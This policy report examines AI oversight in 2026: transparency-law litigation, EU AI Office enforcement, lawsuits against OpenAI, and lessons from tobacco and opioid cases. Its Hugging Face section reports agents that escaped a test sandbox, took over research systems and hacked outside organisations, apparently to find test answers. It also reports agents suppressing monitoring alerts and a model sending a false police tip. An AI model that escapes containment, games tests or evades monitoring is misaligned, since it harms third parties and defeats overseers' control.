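| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial purpose and goes no further than necessary | Laws can survive |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a Supreme Court case | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, relates reasonably to a substantial purpose and is not unduly burdensome | Most disclosure laws survive |

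The two lower tests apply to commercial speech, such as advertising or product labels. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test because it regards the summaries as facts about a product. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supports the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI, and that accurate information about their products helps people decide as consumers and citizens.

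In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they could help customers compare models, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could still win its First Amendment claim as the case developed.

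xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, heard arguments on 18 November 2026. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime, and the case before Judge Bernal is on hold. The appeal directly concerns only whether to suspend the law, so the constitutional questions could remain open for years.

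Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A lawyer who helped write a brief against xAI expects California to win, but warns that companies could use repeated lawsuits to suspend disclosure laws while AI develops quickly, even if the states eventually win.

SB 53 may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than AB 2013 in one respect. AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose facts, such as when they collected their data, while SB 53 requires companies to assess the risk of a catastrophe. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required businesses to give opinions on a contested subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise lawmakers to ask for facts instead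 of judgments.

SB 53 lets companies describe their policies in their own words. When the Ninth Circuit blocked a law on social media reports in 2024, it suggested that a state could require companies to disclose policies they already had. The freedom that makes SB 53's promises hard to enforce may therefore make the law easier to defend in court. A law that required companies to discuss specific risks in a set way would make their disclosures easier to compare, but it would also strengthen their argument that the state was dictating what they say.

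## What has the EU's AI Office done with its powers so far?

The EU's AI Office can demand documents that AI companies don't publish, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to punish companies that withhold them. In the four months after that date, it asked more than 30 developers for information and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. By early December, there were no reports that it had fined anyone or ordered a change to any model.

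### From a letter to a fine

| Power | What the Office can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies in August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
| Model evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint experts to do it | None |
| Ordered measures | Require a company to comply or to reduce a risk | None |
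| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit a model's availability or take it off the EU market | None, though a spokesman raised the possibility in September |
| Fine | Take up to 3% of worldwide turnover | None, though formal proceedings may be close |

The Office will usually start with a request, but it doesn't have to use every power in turn. As Christoph explains, it can go straight to an evaluation when its panel of scientific advisers issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. Only a fine requires the Commission to open formal proceedings.

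The Commission can fine a company merely for refusing to answer, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini points out in Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In the earlier example, a developer cut a promised two-week biology test to three days. If the Commission couldn't fine it for refusing to answer, the developer would withhold its test logs and leave the Office to prove the breach some other way. Because refusal is a separate offence, the Office only has to prove that the developer withheld the logs. The penalty works less well against lies, because somebody first has to notice that an answer is false.

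Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, the Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it. This access can go beyond what the developer gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Brundage and colleagues wanted similar secrecy for private auditors, so that a company couldn't prepare its next model for the same tests.

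In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the company broke the law. California's SB 53 has no equivalent.

The same regulation gives companies several rights:

- A demand for access must specify what the company has to provide and by when.
- The company can object to an outside expert who isn't independent or qualified.
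- Before a fine, it has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing.
- It can then see the documents those findings cite, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file, but its own employees can't.
- The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time in court.

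Three weeks is a short time to answer a complicated case, although a company can ask for more time. The longer delay is likely to come afterwards, because a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Google's challenge to its 2017 shopping fine took seven years.

### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, describes the Office as very cooperative until then. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

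The Commission did not name the developers it wrote to. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said it hadn't written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

Accounts of the questions differ slightly. Borak lists safety, security and how companies train their models, and Nemko Digital adds copyright. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen named security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that five days earlier she had told the Office's scientific advisers that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The lists may all be accurate, because developers of models with systemic risk received extra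 questions.

In May, Christoph suggested asking every company that signed the EU's Code of Practice to show how it was keeping its commitments. Unlike waiting for an accident, this would make such requests routine and expose gaps before they became accepted practice. The August round of questions, which went to many companies at once, came close to that. But the Commission hasn't published the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether it found any gaps or whether a company fixed one because it had to answer.

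### The first contested case

The Office's first serious dispute concerns two incidents involving models that were still being tested. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during a test and attacked three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

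The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before it gained its powers, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies volunteered documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates them to October.

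The Commission's public statements sounded tougher than its requests. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for AI companies to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Office's next reported step, in November, was to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

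On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesman said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, Stanciuc writes.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice. The Commission had said it would place more trust in companies that signed and send more requests to those that didn't. Signing has evidently not protected either company from questions about a serious incident.

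### Does the research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. The Act also defines a "provider" as a company that places a model on the market. On a narrow reading of the Act, a company therefore has no duties for a model it is still testing, even if the test goes badly.

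Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing" and that an agent's escape hardly amounts to putting it into service. If he is right, the AI Office would have no case against OpenAI over the break-in, though the company might still be liable under other laws, as a lawsuit in California alleges.

The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official told Euronews on condition of anonymity, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some of Hugging Face's EU customers were affected. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents might also count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

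The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act.

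But this wording doesn't settle the dispute, because a duty to manage risks from development could apply only to models that eventually reach the market. The answer may also differ between the two models that OpenAI said were involved. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, the exemption would be much harder to invoke for it than for the stronger, unreleased model.

Herbosch (2026), a member of the AI Office's scientific panel, concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that a gap in the law may exempt future incidents.

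The companies could also object that both incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to issue fines on 2 August. However, the duties had already applied for almost a year.

Even if the Commission wins, its version of the rule leaves much of the danger uncovered. A developer that tested a dangerous model carelessly would face no penalty if the model happened not to escape. A developer whose model attacked only organisations outside the EU might not face one either. The Office's strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, is also nearly useless here because the model never entered the market. The Office would have to rely on fines or on any commitments the companies offer.

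If the companies offered to improve how they contain their tests, the Commission could make those commitments binding and close the case. Such a settlement might make people in the EU safer sooner than years in court would, but other developers wouldn't learn whether the Act covers their own tests.

### Does the Office have enough people?

At the end of July the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. Other counts of the safety staff that summer range from 36, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), to more than 40, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

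The two teams have 72 people between them, little more than two for each company that received an August request, and they have other work to do. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to these two teams, the total would be 110. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

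Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, thinks the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This seems sensible, since Gujarat's pollution inspectors achieved more by choosing their targets than by visiting sites at random. A team of 38 could study five companies in some depth but could hardly do the same for 30.

The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, who led the auditing proposal discussed earlier. Most members have academic jobs, so they can't replace full-time staff, but the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations without a separate selection process.

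The rules on independence may make the best-qualified experts harder to appoint. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether that person has had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. People who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working with the companies that make them. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but a developer could use the connection to challenge an appointment.

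The Panel met on 9 October to discuss the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Panel's experts warned that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate safety and security practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. The Office's channels for complaints and whistleblowers could help, because an employee may be the only person who can contradict a company's written answer.

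The Commission used to need companies' consent to examine their models. In spring 2026 it wanted to examine Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and planned to send officials to San Francisco to request access (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The Commission could now order Anthropic to provide access and fine it for refusing, but the Commission would still need people and computers to run the tests. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* calls for the EU to build its own capacity to evaluate models, with the aim of having it working by 2027. Until then, the AI Office will probably depend heavily on outside experts or on the developers' own test results.

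In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories similarly argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computer use and test results, and the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

### Four months without a fine

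The lack of a fine is weak evidence that the Office is timid. Before fining a company, it has to gather evidence, open proceedings, issue preliminary findings and wait at least three weeks for a reply. The Digital Services Act gives a rough idea of the pace. Its duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and it imposed the first fine in December 2025, 28 months after the duties took effect. At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act would come in December 2028.

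By that standard, the Office has been fairly quick. It sent requests within three weeks, and opening proceedings in December or January would be about as fast as the Commission was with X. Christoph thinks the early cases under the Digital Services Act made some platforms take the law more seriously long before anyone paid a fine. But X is a reason not to expect too much, since two years under investigation didn't prompt it to assess the risks of Grok.

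Four months is too short for outsiders to rule out less flattering explanations for the Office's caution. It may lack the staff for a technical evaluation, or doubt that its legal argument would survive in court. It may also fear American retaliation. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

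If OpenAI and Anthropic now ran safer tests, it would be just as hard to credit the Office. Both companies had reason to improve after the embarrassing incidents, and the US Federal Trade Commission reportedly also demanded safety documents from them in October. The November questions about what the companies have changed may eventually help, especially if the Office checks the answers against the companies' own records. Evaluating one of their models would be stronger evidence than another round of letters that the Office intends to use its powers.

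## Can lawsuits after the harm change what AI companies do?

On 16 November 2026, while the EU was still questioning OpenAI about its models' attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for endangering and misleading the public. He relied on general duties that apply to every business, so he didn't need a law written for this kind of accident. But courts usually get involved only after something has gone wrong, and they can take years to decide.

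### When do lawsuits work better than safety rules?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell compared liability, which makes a company pay for harm afterwards, with safety regulation, which sets the precautions it must take beforehand. He used four tests: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

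Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works well when the company knows more about the risk than a regulator does. AI developers know far more than officials about how their chatbots behave, which favours liability for ordinary harms such as bad medical advice. Their advantage is smaller for catastrophic risks, because governments hold secret information about biological weapons and foreign hackers, and developers don't fully understand their own models.

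Powerful AI companies can pay for ordinary harms. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate case, puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion, so the company could easily pay damages for a death or a hacked database. But a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, and insurance may not cover the rest. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned in a stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

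A company may also escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly across many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. This weakens liability as a low chance of detection weakens a fine. Some ordinary AI harms are easy to trace because a chatbot's users often have a transcript. But there might be no record of which model helped create an engineered disease, and its maker might have used several.

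Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because regulators have to inspect careful and careless companies alike, while courts spend nothing on a company that never harms anyone. The saving is large when accidents are rare, but it matters little if a single accident could kill thousands of people.

The tests mostly favour lawsuits for ordinary AI harms, but they favour rules set in advance for catastrophes, because a company might be unable to pay or nobody might be able to trace the harm. Shavell recommended using both, and argued that obeying a regulation shouldn't always protect a company from liability. Otherwise it would have no reason to take a cheap precaution that the regulator had overlooked.

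### What happened at Hugging Face?

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. The models ran as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. They ran inside a "sandbox", a computer environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

The agents got out, took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test they were taking. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

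OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, and only because Hugging Face told it. It announced the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

The damage was therefore modest, and OpenAI could easily afford to pay for it. But the same failure could be much worse with a more capable model or a more important target. It soon emerged that OpenAI's agents had also tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and had entered an Australian government health database, and that a model made by Anthropic had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

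### How did California build its case?

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. He sued 47 days later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

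If those figures are right, the public had heard about at most a third of the incidents. The higher figure came out because a state official investigated, after months of voluntary disclosure had not revealed it. OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for the gap, since some incidents could have been trivial or still under review.

The state says its investigation produced little else. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Vinyas (2026) argues in *Vinyas's Shortform* that if OpenAI did stonewall in this way, its public statements about transparency would be hard to believe.

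Going to court gives the state stronger tools for getting evidence. If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, both sides can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, and the judge can penalise a party that refuses. California could then compare what OpenAI's engineers knew in the weeks before the attack with what the company was telling the public.

### What must the state prove?

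The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California also relies on public nuisance, an old legal claim against people who interfere with rights that a community shares, for example by blocking a road or fouling a river. The state makes three main allegations:

- OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, although it had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
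- It acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.
- Its testing created a public nuisance that threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

The claim about misleading statements is probably the easiest to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's promises with its internal records and doesn't need to find a customer who lost money by believing those promises. Vinyas points out that the state also counts the agents' tricks, such as impersonation and using stolen credentials, as deceptive acts by the company.

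Like AI auditors, a court hearing the unfairness claim would have no accepted standard for how secure a sandbox must be. The judge would have to decide how much protection was enough for a model whose abilities OpenAI was still measuring. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that the protection was too weak, but a court couldn't determine from it what to require next time.

Nuisance is the least certain claim. California's courts have been fairly receptive, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld much of a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2021 and threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of opioids. OpenAI could also argue that any nuisance has ended, since in August it announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring.

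OpenAI would have more trouble blaming the models. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its sandbox was flawed. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, also bars the developers and users of an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### What would OpenAI lose?

The state is seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It is suing both OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group, so one violation could cost them $5,000 together. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total could reach $400,000. It would take 40,000 violations at that rate to offset the $200 million gained from an early release in the earlier example.

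That many violations is possible. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants, and the courts counted violations by the number of misleading marketing materials in circulation. They found almost 242,000 violations, which at $1,250 each made a penalty of $302 million. OpenAI's statements about safety reached a very large audience, so the size of a penalty could again depend far more on how violations are counted than on the amount per violation.

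California also wants OpenAI to return money it improperly obtained and give up profits from the alleged violations. This could be expensive in a case about a product on sale, but OpenAI was testing experimental models, and it is hard to tell which profits came from careless testing. The state might argue that cheaper and faster testing increased the earnings of later products, though it would struggle to estimate by how much.

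The most important request is for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Fines on large technology companies have usually achieved less than orders backed by growing penalties. California's law allows such orders but sets a low penalty for disobeying them, at most $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counting separately. That comes to about $2.2 million a year, whereas Google faced up to $12 million a day in its European shopping case. A California judge can also hold a company or its executives in contempt of court, which would probably worry them more.

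OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said OpenAI had responded with a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to the affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a system for disclosing future incidents. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the state's account of the subpoenas.

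The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents, but it is no defense against the allegation that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. Bonta may bring further cases. In September he said his office was looking "very closely" at Anthropic too (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

### Why did California not use its AI law?

The case includes no claim under SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, and Vinyas's breakdown of the claims doesn't list a breach of SB 53 either.

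The most likely reason is that the law was too narrow. The attack hurt nobody, so it didn't meet the law's definition of a critical incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, regards this gap as a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

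Bonta might still have invoked SB 53's rules against breaking a safety framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, since California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public. But those policies may not be part of the published framework. OpenAI could also have disputed what its framework meant, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex, and whether a break-in at one company had anything to do with a catastrophe as the law defines it.

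SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the amount in the Unfair Competition Law, but it does not allow court orders. The Unfair Competition Law, an older law written for dishonest businesses, therefore gave the state a better way to change OpenAI's testing than SB 53, which it had passed for frontier developers.

### Who else is suing?

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and got children addicted, and that OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable despite knowing the dangers. Florida wants a court to stop these practices and to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable on the grounds that he decided which features to release. The personal claim could deter an executive more than a much larger fine on the company.

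Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and vulnerable adults when California sued. OpenAI has replied that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

Another group of states has so far only written a letter. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists 15 states that told OpenAI to preserve its documents and protect employees who report wrongdoing. They also want it to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it can show that such tests are safe. This would amount to prior approval, and the states would have to persuade a judge to impose it.

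Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in November. They are using the same Unfair Competition Law as Bonta but ask only for a court order, because private plaintiffs can't collect the law's civil penalties. They must also show that they lost money or property of their own. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a group can sometimes do this by showing that it diverted staff and resources to fight the practice.

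Private plaintiffs have brought more conventional cases over chatbots. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence and of selling a defective product without proper warnings. In April a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions. He had used it to write false psychological reports about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

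All these cases appear to be at an early stage. The private plaintiffs have a harder task than the states, because they must connect the chatbot to a particular injury. If a depressed teenager talks to ChatGPT for months before dying by suicide, the company can point to the earlier illness, trouble at school or warnings that the family missed.

### Have any AI companies changed because of a lawsuit?

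The best evidence so far comes from lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of her case to go ahead. That November the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, and about a month later, in September 2025, the company introduced parental controls.

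Neither company had lost in court, so they may have made the changes to limit future claims or repair their reputations. Legislators and the Federal Trade Commission were also asking questions, so the lawsuits can't be given sole credit. The changes may fall short of what the companies promised. Florida disputes OpenAI's claims about its parental controls at the start of its complaint.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. They did not publish the terms. The families may have received money sooner and avoided a painful trial, but no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and other developers learned little about what the law requires.

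The evidence on testing is even weaker. OpenAI announced its stricter safeguards in August, before Bonta announced his investigation and almost three months before he sued. It may have expected legal trouble, but it also had obvious reasons to stop its models from taking over its systems again.

### Four decades of tobacco cases

Smokers began suing American tobacco companies in 1954, soon after scientists linked smoking to cancer. The companies fought every case, and for four decades they paid no damages. Plaintiffs often ran out of money, and juries tended to think smokers had chosen the risk. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court overturned the award, and the family eventually dropped the case.

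Starting in 1994, the states avoided the argument about personal choice by suing for their own losses, mainly the public money they had spent treating sick smokers. Four states settled separately, and the other 46 signed a joint agreement with the largest tobacco companies in November 1998.

The agreement was worth about $206 billion over 25 years. It also banned cigarette billboards and cartoons in cigarette advertisements, and closed the industry bodies that had spread doubt about the science. Cigarette makers promptly raised prices to cover the payments, which probably discouraged smoking more than some of the advertising rules did. Teenage smoking then fell sharply, but higher taxes, public campaigns and bans on indoor smoking also contributed.

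Minnesota's separate case did the most to expose what the companies had known. The state insisted on public access to the internal documents its lawyers had obtained. These eventually came to around 35 million pages, and researchers still use them.

The federal government also sued the tobacco industry, in 1999. A judge found in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades and ordered them to publish corrections. The corrections began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017, after 11 years of appeals and arguments over the wording.

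### Purdue and the opioid crisis

The opioid cases show that a large payment can fail to change what a company does. Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a powerful painkiller, in 1996 and told doctors that it was less addictive than other opioids. In 2007 a Purdue company and three executives pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and paid more than $600 million. Purdue kept promoting the drug, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty again, to crimes it had committed over the decade after the first plea.

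Purdue stopped promoting opioids to doctors in February 2018, when hundreds of local governments were suing it. By then, many people who had become addicted to prescription pills had switched to heroin or fentanyl, so the change came too late to help them.

Kentucky's case against Purdue shows that a private settlement can hide evidence. The state settled for $24 million in 2015 and agreed to destroy its copies of millions of pages of company documents. The testimony of Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned Purdue, remained under seal. Journalists fought in court for years to unseal the file, and the public first read the testimony in 2019. Meanwhile, other states were building their own cases without this evidence.

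Purdue also failed Shavell's test of ability to pay. It filed for bankruptcy in 2019 facing far more in claims than it could pay, after the Sacklers had taken more than $10 billion out of the company. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have protected the family from further suits. A judge approved a new plan worth about $7.4 billion in November 2025, more than six years after the bankruptcy began.

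Lawsuits against richer defendants brought quicker results. In 2022 Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors completed a settlement of up to $26 billion with states and local governments. The distributors agreed to share their data through an independent clearing house that can detect suspicious orders. Johnson & Johnson, which had already left the opioid business, agreed not to sell opioids for ten years.

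| Case | Started | Main result | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| States against tobacco companies | 1994 | Money, marketing limits and internal documents, 1998 | 4 |
| Federal government against tobacco companies | 1999 | Published corrections, from 2017 | 18 |
| California counties and cities against lead paint makers | 2000 | $305 million, 2019 | 19 |
| Local governments against opioid companies | 2014 | National settlement, 2022 | 8 |
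| California against Johnson & Johnson over mesh implants | 2016 | $302 million, final in 2023 | 7 |

### Can a court act quickly enough for AI?

Even the fastest of these cases took four years, which is a long time in AI. When Florida sued in June 2026, OpenAI's flagship model was GPT-5.5, and by November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A judgment in 2030 about the sandbox OpenAI used in July 2026 would concern equipment and models the company had probably abandoned years earlier.

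A judge can order temporary changes before trial if the state shows that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm. California's law covers practices a company "proposes" to carry out as well as past ones, so the state does not have to wait for another attack. But a judge may hesitate to control technical research on incomplete evidence, especially if OpenAI says it has already fixed the problem.

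A settlement would be faster. California could ask for independent checks of OpenAI's sandboxes, prompt reports of every escape and a fixed penalty for each breach. Facebook's first privacy order shows the risk of leaving the details to the company and an assessor it pays. Minnesota's example suggests that California should also insist on publishing the evidence, except for details that would help hackers.

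The evidence may be the lawsuit's most valuable result. Internal messages could show whether engineers warned about the sandbox and who decided to continue, which neither a safety framework nor a test of the model can reveal. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony from METR that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Documents from the case could help legislators judge whether such monitoring is good enough.

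Lawsuits can also discourage candour, as strict enforcement of SB 53 might. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. This gives other developers a reason to put less in writing. A legal duty to report such incidents would weaken that incentive, because developers could then also be penalised for not reporting them.

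Courts can't undo a catastrophe, so lawsuits are more useful after a near miss, when the company can still pay and a judge can still order it to change. The attack on Hugging Face was a near miss, and California could act on it only because Hugging Face noticed the intruders and OpenAI admitted they were its own.

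## Can powerful companies reshape or hollow out the rules?

California's AI law didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face because the attack injured nobody. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 probably would have. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, it required developers to report models that acted on their own or escaped human control, even before any harm, if the incident was evidence of a greater risk of disaster. The version New York adopted uses California's narrower definition.

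Companies can weaken a law by lobbying over its text. They can also satisfy it with paperwork, or become so useful to a government that officials hesitate to enforce it.

### How did the state laws become weaker?

Both laws descend from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
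| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Duty to report stolen model weights even if nobody is hurt | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 1047 also required yearly outside audits, safety precautions before training began and a way to shut a model down completely. Its fines grew with the cost of the model. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing could have faced $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for the next, though only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The $300 million fine would exceed the $200 million gain from early release in the example above.

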